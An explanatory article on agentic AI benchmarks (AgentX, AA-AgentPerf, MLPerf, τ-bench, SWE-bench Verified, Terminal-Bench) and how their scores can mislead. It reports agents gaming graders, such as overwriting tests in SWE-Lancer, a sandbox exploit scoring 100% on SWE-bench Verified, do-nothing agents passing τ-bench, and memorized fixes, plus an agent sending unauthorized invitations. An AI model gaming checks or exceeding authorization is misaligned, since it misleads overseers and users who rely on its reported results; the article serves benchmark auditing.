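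A model that reads synthetic text might stop after a few words, so the server must ignore the model's stop signal and generate as many tokens as the recording specifies. NVIDIA's *InferenceX AgentX MVP Benchmark*, a guide to an early version of AgentX, explains that the test would otherwise measure when the model stops.

The second problem is speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The speedup depends on how many drafted tokens the model accepts, and synthetic text would distort that number. AgentX therefore measures the acceptance rate on real coding text from another benchmark, SPEED-Bench, and makes the server accept drafted tokens at that rate. This correction is reasonable, but it means that the acceptance rate, which affects the server's speed, comes from a different test.

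AgentX also limits how much ordinary memory a test can use, because a server with more of it can store more history outside its GPUs. A test that uses a quarter of a server's GPUs may use at most a quarter of the server's ordinary memory.

The version matters when reading an AgentX result. The early version measures for 30 minutes by default and can start anywhere in a session, rather than only in the middle half. AIPerf marks results as valid if they pass certain automatic checks, but NVIDIA warns that these checks don't cover the starting range. Two runs can therefore both be marked valid even if they replayed quite different work.

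### Whose sessions these are

AgentX 1.0 contains 393 sessions, chosen from a collection that then held 8,271. Of the chosen sessions, 175 (44%) include subagents. The median session with subagents launches them on four occasions, each lasting a little over two minutes.

All the sessions come from one product and from people who agreed to have them recorded. SemiAnalysis calls them its own internal traces, so they largely reflect how one research firm writes software. Other coding agents may shorten their history sooner, give their models different tools or use subagents less.

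Each session must have at least 20 requests, which removes quick questions and small edits. Since history grows with every step, this rule probably makes the typical prompt longer and prefix reuse more important than in Claude Code traffic as a whole. Another rule makes the workload lighter by excluding sessions with more than ten subagents running at once, where the bursts of requests would be largest. SemiAnalysis also removes the short calls that give a session its title or monitor its security, although a real server has to handle them.

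AA-AgentPerf, a rival benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, also replays coding agents, but its prompts average about 27,000 tokens, less than a fifth of the AgentX median. An average and a median are not directly comparable, and Artificial Analysis cuts its sessions off at about 131,000 tokens. Still, the two sets of sessions, both reasonable examples of coding agent traffic, put very different demands on memory. A system that does best on AgentX because it can store long histories might lose that advantage with shorter ones.

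AgentX has a second dataset for models that accept at most 256,000 tokens. It drops the longest requests, and the median input falls to 88,768 tokens. Results from the two datasets should not appear in the same ranking.

### How a faster server gets later requests sooner

AgentX counts live clients, each of which replays one session at a time. When a session has subagents, the closed loop described earlier makes the main agent wait for the slowest subagent. In the invented session below, B and C are subagents, and the second server takes twice as long as the first to answer each call. Times are in seconds.

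| Request | When the client sends it | Faster server | Slower server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, main agent | At the start | Sent at 0, done at 10 | Sent at 0, done at 20 |
| B, subagent | 3 seconds after A is done | Sent at 13, done at 23 | Sent at 23, done at 43 |
| C, subagent | 3 seconds after A is done | Sent at 13, done at 33 | Sent at 23, done at 63 |
| D, main agent | 2 seconds after B and C are done | Sent at 35 | Sent at 65 |

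The faster server receives D 30 seconds sooner. The example also shows why one client can have several requests open at once, so 50 clients may produce well over 50 simultaneous requests when their subagents start together.

The replay measures each pause from the end of one reply to the start of the next request, so the pauses stay the same on the original and new servers. If it measured from the start of one request to the start of the next, each pause would include the original server's reply time, and the replay would add the new server's reply time to it.

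Closed-loop replay makes servers harder to compare. In the same hour, a faster server gets further through its sessions, where prompts tend to be longer, and may start sessions that the slower server never reaches. SPEC would require both servers to do exactly the same work, but here they do not. SemiAnalysis acknowledges this and notes that the variation is largest with few clients, when each session makes up more of the total.

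### Reading the throughput-interactivity curve

AgentX reports its results as a graph rather than a single score. SemiAnalysis repeats the test with different numbers of clients and plots each run as a point. One axis shows output throughput per chip, which is the total number of tokens generated per second for all clients, divided by the number of chips. The other shows interactivity, the speed at which one client receives tokens once a reply has begun.

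Interactivity comes from the gaps between successive tokens. SemiAnalysis takes the 90th percentile, the length that 90% of the gaps do not exceed. If that is 20 milliseconds, interactivity is

$$\frac{1}{0.020\ \text{s}} = 50\ \text{tokens per second}$$

With more clients, the server can process more requests together, which usually raises throughput per chip. Each client then receives its tokens more slowly. A vendor can therefore publish a high throughput figure by choosing a result with so many clients that every user waits too long.

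Suppose two chips give these results:

| Interactivity (tokens per second for each client) | Chip A's throughput | Chip B's throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 60 | 200 | 350 |

Chip A has the higher peak, but a company that has promised its programmers 60 tokens per second would get 75% more work from chip B. SemiAnalysis therefore advises buyers to choose the response speed they need and compare systems at that speed. The curves of real systems also cross in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, where AMD's MI355X beats NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 on only part of the curve.

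The same article warns that these curves reflect software as well as chips. NVIDIA's older Hopper chips did poorly with the model Kimi K3, partly because nobody had yet written the specialized code that the model needs on them. Months of software work could raise the curve on the same hardware.

Interactivity also leaves out the wait before a reply begins, known as time to first token. At 50 tokens per second, the median reply of 444 tokens takes about nine seconds to generate. A five-second wait at the start would lengthen the step by more than half without changing interactivity. An agent waits again at every step, so a buyer needs both figures. Each should preferably include a percentile as well as an average, because a few slow subagents can hold up the main agent even when most requests start promptly.

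### What the replay loses

AgentX represents tools only as recorded pauses. If the login repair described earlier were one of the sessions, the replay would pause for as long as the tests took on the volunteer's computer, so a faster processor for running tools would make no difference. Some of the pause may be time taken by a person rather than a tool, as in the OpenClaw session.

The pauses still affect the server. While an agent waits ten minutes for a test suite, its history occupies memory that other sessions could use, but if the server deletes the history, it has to process the whole prompt again. AIPerf's early version therefore preserves the pauses within each session. It skips ahead only when no client has work for the server and the next request is more than ten seconds away. It then moves every session forward by the same amount.

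Because the recording fixes every request, the model's output, whether a correct repair or nonsense, has no effect on later requests. NVIDIA's *Agent Trace Replay* describes the same limit in a similar tool: "the model does not repeat its decisions and tools are not executed again".

Reply lengths also come from the recorded Claude sessions, whichever model the server runs, so AgentX is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job. Suppose one model costs $2 per million output tokens and needs 50,000 of them for a repair, while another costs $1 per million and needs 150,000. Ignoring input costs, the first repair costs 10 cents and the second 15 cents, but a per-token comparison would make the second model look half as expensive. SemiAnalysis tells readers to compare servers that run the same model, which avoids this problem.

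AgentX also prevents sharing between sessions. Many Claude Code sessions begin with the same instructions and tool definitions, which a real server might process once and reuse for everyone. AgentX gives each session separate block codes and uses its markers to keep unrelated sessions apart. This stops the cache from becoming unrealistically effective as the same 393 sessions repeat, but it also removes some reuse that would happen on a real server.

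The proxy could not record everything, because model providers add hidden formatting to prompts, encrypt some of the model's reasoning, and convert images into tokens in ways the client cannot see. AgentX uses placeholders for the missing content.

SemiAnalysis acknowledges that AgentX cannot show whether the model wrote correct code, chose the right tool, followed a company's policy or completed the original task. Quilici and colleagues do report a separate accuracy check for every published point. Without such a check, a server setting that made the model faster by making its answers worse would score better on the replay.

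### AA-AgentPerf and MLPerf

Two other serving benchmarks are designed differently. The industry consortium MLCommons added agentic workloads to MLPerf, its family of AI speed tests, in July 2026.

| | AgentX 1.0 | AA-AgentPerf | MLPerf agentic workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of sessions | People using Claude Code | Three open models repairing public code | Coding tasks and simulated business requests |
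| At a tool call | Recorded pause | Simulated delay, about 1 second at the median | Check against a reference |
| Main result | Output throughput per chip against interactivity | First agents per megawatt, now total throughput against output speed | Throughput against speed per user |
| Test data | Public | Private, with a sample for tuning | Public |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes sessions in which DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 4.7 and Kimi K2.5 worked on problems in public software projects through OpenCode, an open-source harness. No person took part in the sessions, so the recordings contain none of the interruptions and changes of mind found in everyday work. But this setup is easier to describe and repeat than the habits of one firm's staff.

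After each tool call, AA-AgentPerf waits for a time drawn from real durations for that kind of tool, up to five seconds. This limit excludes the rare long commands that took up most of the tool time in Zhu and colleagues' logs. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a server keeps an agent's history in memory during a long wait, such as a ten-minute build. Simulated agents also send requests more often than real agents with slow tools, so a real installation might serve more agents than the test suggests, if it has enough memory to hold their histories.

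At launch, the main result was the number of concurrent agents per megawatt. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then searches between the last number that passed and the first that failed (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). The easiest target for DeepSeek V4 Pro required at least 20 tokens per second for three quarters of requests and a first token within ten seconds for 95% of them. The hardest required 180 tokens per second and a first token within three seconds. These limits define what it means to support an agent, while most vendors' claims about supported agents leave that undefined.

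The per-megawatt figure is less complete because it counts the power drawn by the accelerators and their attached memory but not by CPUs, networking or cooling. For example, if 60 agents run on accelerators that draw 12 kilowatts, the figure is 5,000 agents per megawatt. If the other equipment draws another 6 kilowatts, a data center could support only about 3,300 agents for each megawatt it buys.

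Artificial Analysis has since made total throughput its primary result, and reports it per megawatt, per accelerator and per dollar of hourly rent. The total includes input tokens, even cached ones. A request with 27,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens therefore adds 27,150 to this total, but only 150 to the output throughput that AgentX reports. The huge difference between the two figures comes almost entirely from which tokens they count.

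Artificial Analysis gives vendors 500 sample sessions but keeps the test set private so that they cannot optimize for it. Everything in AgentX is public, so anyone can repeat a result or find the cause of a slow run. Quilici and colleagues credit AgentX with more than 70 improvements to widely used serving software, and argue that most will also help real traffic. The cache fix on DeepSeek-V4 probably will, since any agent with a long history could trigger the same fault. But because the 393 sessions are public, developers could also make changes that help mainly with those sessions.

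A comparison of chips can be unfair even when the test set is private. For the first AA-AgentPerf results, NVIDIA supplied the settings for its B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis prepared those for AMD's MI355X and NVIDIA's older H200. Artificial Analysis cautioned that the MI355X and H200 probably had more room for improvement, so part of NVIDIA's lead over AMD may have been due to who chose the settings.

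The MLPerf workloads cover business processes as well as coding. Xu (2026), in *Workato co-builds the first MLPerf Enterprise Agentic Inference Benchmark*, describes more than 900 sessions with over 30,000 turns, split between the two. Workato, which sells software for automating business processes, supplied realistic tools, rules and task structures, then generated artificial customer requests to run through them. A business agent typically starts with a very long set of instructions and finishes within a few turns. Thousands of conversations share that opening text, so the largest gain comes from sending each conversation to a machine that has already processed that text. AgentX deliberately prevents this kind of sharing, so it could not be used to compare how well systems do it.

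MLPerf covers subagents less than AgentX does. In *Multi-Turn Agentic Benchmark*, the guide to running multi-turn conversations with MLCommons' software, the client sends one request at a time for each conversation, so the bursts of requests that AgentX gets from parallel subagents would not occur within a conversation.

The first results show how much still depends on the chosen point and unit. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its new Vera Rubin system delivered more than ten times the throughput per kilowatt of its GB300 system with Kimi K3, when every user had to receive at least 50 tokens per second on average. The underlying figures are:

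| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Time to first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |

Vera Rubin's throughput is about 11 times the GB300's per unit of power and 28 times per accelerator. The per-accelerator lead is larger because each Vera Rubin accelerator has about two and a half times the power allowance. The GB300 also ran somewhat faster than the minimum of 50 tokens per second for each user, so it might have served more users at exactly that speed. Both systems met the minimum speed, but the slowest tenth of Vera Rubin's requests waited at least 4.7 seconds for a first token, about twice the GB300's figure. None of these differences would reverse so large a lead, but they could change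 the result of a closer comparison.

MLCommons reviews submitted results, and NVIDIA published the Vera Rubin figures while they were still provisional. Employees of NVIDIA and Intel chaired the group that designed the workloads, AMD took part, and NVIDIA generated the coding sessions. The involvement of competitors and the open release of the data give some protection against a test that favors one company.

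MLPerf does more than the other two to check the model's output. During the speed test, it compares the tool calls and the intended business action with reference values, which would catch a server that produced fast but broken replies. But an agent can often make a different call that works equally well, and a fixed reference may not allow for it. So MLPerf also has separate runs on SWE-bench Verified, where the model has to solve software problems from start to finish.

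## τ-bench and SWE-bench Verified: scoring a live agent on tasks

SWE-bench Verified, which MLPerf uses for its separate accuracy runs, is a task benchmark in which agents repair real software. In τ-bench, agents serve customers of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Both meet the working test for agent behavior because a live model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. However, both benchmarks have scored some uncompleted tasks as passes and some correctly completed tasks as failures.

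### A delayed flight

In a τ-bench task, the agent receives a written company policy and tools that read or change a database. It then talks to a simulated customer, a second model with private instructions about what to ask for. The customer's wording varies between runs, so each run tests the simulated customer as well as the agent.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon study, describes an airline task about a delayed flight. The agent first calls a tool that returns the customer's record. Under the policy, it may issue a compensation certificate only after changing or canceling the reservation. This customer wants neither, so the agent should refuse to issue one. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one that the answer key's actions would produce. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent's replies contain particular text.

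The task includes the whole agent loop, but its answer key originally included a $150 certificate that the policy didn't allow, so an agent could pass only by issuing it. Cuadron and colleagues removed the certificate from the key, and the correct final database is now identical to the starting one. Unless the grader also requires some text, an agent that never replied to the customer would pass.

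### A missing username

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. In one problem from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the login function searched the database even when there was no username to look for.

An agent would typically search the code for the login function, read it, make an edit and run some tests of its own, and each result would go into the next prompt. The programmers' fix added two lines that stop the function early if the username or password is missing. After the agent finishes, the grader runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some fail on the original code and should pass after a correct repair, while others passed before and should still pass. The agent succeeds only if every test passes.

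### Two conditions for a valid score

*Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that a full loop does not guarantee. **Task validity** means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. **Outcome validity** means that a pass shows the agent did the task.

The certificate task originally lacked task validity because a capable agent could not pass it. A task also lacks validity when an agent can pass it without the ability being tested, for instance by remembering the answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how this could happen with the Django problem. Given the task's identifier and part of its description, but not the code, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote the same two lines.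 OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines too early, before Django checks whether the site uses something else, such as an email address, as the username. Even so, a model that remembers this much needs far less skill to finish the repair.

The silent airline agent exposes a failure of outcome validity, because the grader doesn't distinguish a refusal from silence. The task itself is now reasonable, since a good agent should look up the record and refuse.

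### What the 2025 audit found

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also has items on reporting, and applied it to ten open-source benchmarks. They chose mainly from benchmarks that leading AI companies used between January 2024 and March 2025. Seven of the ten had faults in task validity, and seven had faults in outcome validity.

| Benchmark | Fault | Size of the effect |
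|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | An agent that does nothing passes tasks whose database should stay the same | It passes 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | The tests miss some wrong repairs | About 5% of tasks |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance programming jobs | An agent can overwrite the tests | It can score 100% without doing a job |
| KernelBench, programs for GPUs | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | Correctness overestimated by about 31% |
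| WebArena, tasks on websites | Loose text matching and an unreliable model judge | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, tasks on a desktop computer | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score on browser tasks 28 percentage points too low |

The other four were BIRD (database queries), Cybench (computer security), MLE-bench (machine learning) and GAIA.

In τ-bench's first published scores, GPT-4o solved about 35% of the airline tasks, so an agent that ended every conversation immediately would have beaten it with 38%. That 38% is better read as an upper limit on the share of airline tasks that agents could pass by inaction than as the amount by which τ-bench overestimated real agents, which is how Zhu and colleagues describe it. A real agent may have passed some of these tasks by checking the booking and correctly refusing.

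An agent that printed the entire database did slightly better, scoring 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks. It also passed tasks where the grader looked for a short piece of text, because its output contained that text.

The paper's most quoted finding is that such faults can make performance estimates wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. SWE-Lancer is the extreme case, since an agent's entire score there could be false. This worst case is little guide to how wrong the typical published score was.

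Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent sends the database a command to pause, and the delay reveals whether a guess was right. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't check that it had run, so agents could pass by including the command's text anywhere in a query. This fault raised scores by 32.5%. In another task, agents could reach a forbidden server directly instead of making the application contact it. Closing that shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the repairs reduced the overestimation of performance by 33%.

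The checklist missed faults in both benchmarks. τ-bench got full marks for correct answer keys and solvable tasks because its paper described manual checks, but the Amazon team found wrong keys when they worked through the tasks again. The checklist also listed no exploitable faults in SWE-bench Verified. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later exploit used a weakness in the sandbox to score 100% without solving a single task. Reading a benchmark's documentation is therefore a less reliable way to find faults than solving its tasks and trying to exploit its grader.

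### Tests that pass wrong repairs and fail right ones

The checklist's evidence on SWE-bench Verified comes from Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*. They had a model write extra tests, then ran them on the programmers' fixes and the agents' submitted repairs. When a fix and a repair behaved differently, two researchers checked whether the original tests had missed something.

In one task from the wider SWE-bench collection, an agent had to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data. The original test removed values from both columns of a table in the same rows. The agent's repair deleted missing values from each column separately and reported an error if the columns ended up with different lengths. It passed the test but would fail on any table with a gap in only one column.

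Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. Of the 584 agent repairs that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. The team also corrected faults in the program that reads the test results, which brought the total to 169 wrong repairs. Average scores changed by only around 2%, but many agents had similar scores, so the corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of leaderboard entries and left the top two agents tied. An appendix to the checklist gives the share of entries that changed rank on Verified as 40.9%, but that figure is for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set.

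OpenAI found in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified's tests can also reject correct solutions. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 59.4% of the tasks flawed. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

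In one task, the agent has to make a diagram tool display the types of a program's variables. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name causes an import error before the tests can check it. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematics function but the tests cover three.

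The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose to review, which had already proved difficult. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could solve those from the descriptions alone, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published result was already 80.9%, so only 2.7 percentage points would remain for measuring further improvement.

Weak tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, but these errors do not cancel out when readers compare models. A model that saw the project's later code in training may have learned the function name that a strict test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required and correctly suggested which Django version had introduced it.

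### Repairs, successors and withdrawals

These findings apply to particular versions, and τ-bench has changed a good deal since. Cuadron and colleagues released their corrected tasks as τ-bench Verified. A Princeton leaderboard's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, and the leaderboard offers the other 26 as *τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, builds customer-service agents and has released two successors to the benchmark. In τ²-bench (June 2025), the agent sometimes has to guide the customer through actions that only the customer can take. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announced the next version in March 2026, with repairs based on Amazon's audit and on corrections from Anthropic and others. EvalScope's guide to running the new version, *tau3 bench*, reports more than 75 corrected tasks.

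τ³-bench also adds voice conversations and a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. At launch, GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Finding the right rule was therefore only part of the difficulty. Sierra grades these tasks by whether the agent made the correct changes to the bank's database.

Correcting an answer key does not by itself stop a silent agent from passing, and can even make passing easier, as the certificate task shows. One way to check for this fault is to grade an empty run, in which the agent does nothing. Zhang and colleagues included empty runs among the attempts they scored with τ²-bench's official grader.

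OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to fix problems with the original SWE-bench. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks and discarded 68.3% of them, and OpenAI drew the 500 Verified tasks from the rest. After the February 2026 audit, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Reviewers who investigated with AI agents put the figure at 27.4%, and a separate group of software engineers put it at 34.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two.

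By then, the best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since the sound tasks could account for only 70 points. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests checked for.

OpenAI has not named a replacement. It wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, because the tests in public projects were meant to check one particular change. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, still reports results on 484 of the tasks on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but labels the benchmark "Flawed". Using the benchmark seems defensible for tracking weaker models over time, but bad tests or memorized fixes could entirely account for a gap of a few points between two leading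 models.

### Grading a hotel booking by its final state

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a newer system for testing business agents, uses the same kind of evidence as τ-bench but adds other checks. In an example from *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a customer wants a quiet hotel room, away from elevators and ice machines. At the start, the booking lists no special requests and a support ticket is open. The simulated customer gives the booking number and the details of the request only when the agent asks.

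To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking and close the ticket with the correct resolution. The grader calculates a hash, a short code computed from the database's contents, and compares it with the hash of the correct result. If the agent tells the customer that it has added the request but hasn't, the hashes differ and the agent fails.

The agent must also warn the customer that the hotel may not have a quiet room. This warning isn't recorded in the database and can be worded in many ways, so a second model reads the reply and answers a single yes-or-no question. Narrow questions are safer than asking a model to judge the whole job. In WebArena, a model judge accepted an answer that gave 45 minutes for a walk and 8 for a drive, although the correct total was 63 minutes.

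Grading by final state lets agents take different routes. One agent might read the support ticket first, and another might skip an unnecessary customer lookup. A grader that required a fixed sequence of tool calls would fail one of them even if both reached the correct final state. Cuadron and colleagues found that such differences mattered little in τ-bench. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed the database cut the odds of success by 96%, while each other extra or missing action cut them by 19%. The grading method partly explains this contrast, since it mainly checks the database.

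It is harder to decide how much of the database to compare. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of 201 tasks, checks for changes the user did not authorize. In one type of task, the user asks an agent to move a meeting, and the agent also sends new invitations to people outside the company. A grader that checked only the meeting's time would pass the agent. A hash of all the records would catch the invitations if the system stored them in the database.

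But a full comparison can also reject good work. If an agent wrote "Room away from elevators and ice machines, please" in the booking, the hotel would understand, but the hash would change unless the booking tool standardized the wording. A software test that accepts only one function name has the same fault. Designers can reduce the risk by limiting what agents can enter or by comparing free text separately.

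A final state also doesn't show the order of events. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an agent must get the customer's confirmation before issuing a refund. The database may look the same whether or not the agent asked first, so the grader has to check the transcript. Microsoft also checks tool calls when a task requires or forbids a particular action.

As the support ticket suggests, τ-bench could repair its refusal tasks by requiring the agent to record each refusal and its reason. A correct run would then change the database, so an agent that did nothing would fail.

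### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. There are two common ways to summarize repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent has probability $p_i$ of completing task $i$, and its attempts are independent, then over $N$ tasks

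$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^k$$

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of single attempts. Agent A has a 60% chance on every task, while Agent B always completes the same 60% of tasks and never completes the rest.

| | One attempt | At least one success in four | Four successes in four |
|---|---|---|---|
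| Agent A | 60% | 97% | 13% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Agent A suits a programmer who can try several repairs and recognize a good one. Agent B is better for an airline that can identify the four kinds of request the agent cannot handle and send them to a person. An airline customer usually gets one attempt, and a wrongly canceled booking may be impossible to restore.

In practice, nobody knows $p_i$, and testers have to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent passes $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, an unbiased estimate of its contribution to pass^k is

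$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt passed. With six passes in eight attempts and $k=4$, it is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the observed success rate of 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but that method overestimates reliability on average.

GPT-5.4, the best of the models that Microsoft tested, succeeded on 65.4% of single attempts. It completed 91.1% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 25.2% every time. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so its reliability must vary widely between tasks. Two other models show how much a single-attempt score can hide:

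| | One attempt | At least one success in 20 | 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

Repeated attempts can't correct a faulty grader. In the original τ-bench, GPT-4o's success on retail tasks fell from about 61% on one attempt to about 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. An agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time, so its 38% on the airline tasks stays at 38% however many attempts the test requires. Requiring more successful attempts would therefore make the do-nothing agent look better compared with real ones.

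## Terminal-Bench: how the sandbox affects the score

An agent's score also depends on the sandbox it works in. In Terminal-Bench, agents use a command line to do jobs such as compiling software, configuring a network or analyzing data. When Anthropic varied only the sandbox's resource limits on version 2.0, the same model's score changed by 6 percentage points. The top scores on the benchmark's public ranking differ by much less.

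### A task as a package

Terminal-Bench launched in May 2025 with 80 tasks, each with four parts. The instruction tells the agent what to do. The container holds the files and software the agent starts with, and runs the same way on different machines. The reference solution shows that the task is possible, and the verifier tests and grades the agent's work. For the login repair, the instruction would describe the bug, the container would hold the website's code, the reference solution would be a corrected function, and the verifier would try several passwords.

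Two simple checks catch many faulty tasks. Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark, explains that the reference solution must score 1 and an agent that does nothing must score 0. The τ-bench task about the flight certificate would have failed the second check. Reviewers also run agents told to cheat, to find weaknesses in the verifier before the task is released.

Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, starts a sandbox for each attempt, lets the agent work and then runs the verifier. The tester chooses the version of the tasks, the sandbox host, the harness, the model and the number of attempts, and a score is hard to reproduce without these details. The example in Terminal-Bench's instructions uses version 4.0.0, the cloud provider Modal, Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 and five attempts per task.

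Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run the agent and the verifier in separate containers, so the agent can't overwrite the tests, which agents could do in SWE-Lancer. When the agent stops, Harbor copies the agent's output, such as source code or a database snapshot, into the verifier's container. Harbor also keeps the output, so testers can grade it again if the verifier changes.

The current version, 4.0, has 66 tasks. The Terminal-Bench team produced it by fixing 19 tasks and removing eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, two had solutions online, two led models to refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Version numbers now show how much work an update requires of testers. If the first number changes, they must run the agents again. If the second changes, they can regrade saved output, and if the third changes, old results remain valid.

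Such repairs can change scores substantially. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. After the team fixed them in version 2.1, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, although the agents' order barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). A difference in set-up distorts comparisons more when it affects only some agents.

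### What the sandbox fixes

| Part of the sandbox | What it determines | How it can change a score |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The code and data the agent starts with | A leftover answer can give away the solution |
| Packages | The software already installed | Installing missing software takes memory and time |
| Network | What the agent can download or look up | The agent may find a published solution, or a website may change |
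| Processor | How quickly programs run | Slow builds use up the time limit |
| Memory | How much data programs can hold at once | The system may stop a sandbox that exceeds its limit |
| Time | How long the agent can work | A slow model may not finish |

Designers can keep files and packages unchanged by storing them in the container, but they don't control the websites an agent visits. One early Terminal-Bench task asked agents to download a YouTube video. Merrill and Shaw (2025), two of the benchmark's developers, report that YouTube kept changing its defenses against automated downloads, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next.

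Some environments are also hard to run. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure issues limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. A score on 477 problems is not quite comparable to a score on all 500, especially if the missing ones are unusually demanding.

### How resource limits moved scores by 6 points

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began with a mismatch between the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the official ranking. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of sandbox errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

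The cause was how Anthropic enforced the limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task, but sandbox software needs two settings, the amount it guarantees a container and the amount at which it stops the container. Anthropic had used the recommended figure for both, so if a task's figure was 2 gigabytes, an installation that briefly needed 2.1 could end the attempt. The company that hosted sandboxes for the official ranking let containers briefly exceed the recommended amount.

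To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The main results were:

| Resource limit | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

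Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly affected the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit from there raised success by almost 4 points but cut errors by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of this gain. The rest came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy tests.

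One task, fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, shows why this can favor some models over others. Some models begin by installing Python's usual data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the math themselves with Python's built-in tools, which works under either limit. Both limits are reasonable, but a tight one tests how economically an agent works, while a loose one tests how well it uses a large machine.

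Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench. It ran 227 problems ten times each and raised the available memory to as much as five times the normal amount. Scores rose by 1.54 points, probably because repairing existing code usually needs less memory than Terminal-Bench's tasks.

The gaps between leading models are often smaller than these effects. In September 2026, the top five scores on Harbor's official ranking for Terminal-Bench 2.1 were 87.4%, 87.0%, 86.7%, 86.7% and 85.8%. Taking 6 points off the top score would move it to seventh place. Anthropic measured that 6-point difference on version 2.0, and it is an extreme case because it compares the strictest setting with no limit. Across more moderate settings, the spread was just under 2 points, still wider than the gap between first and fifth place.

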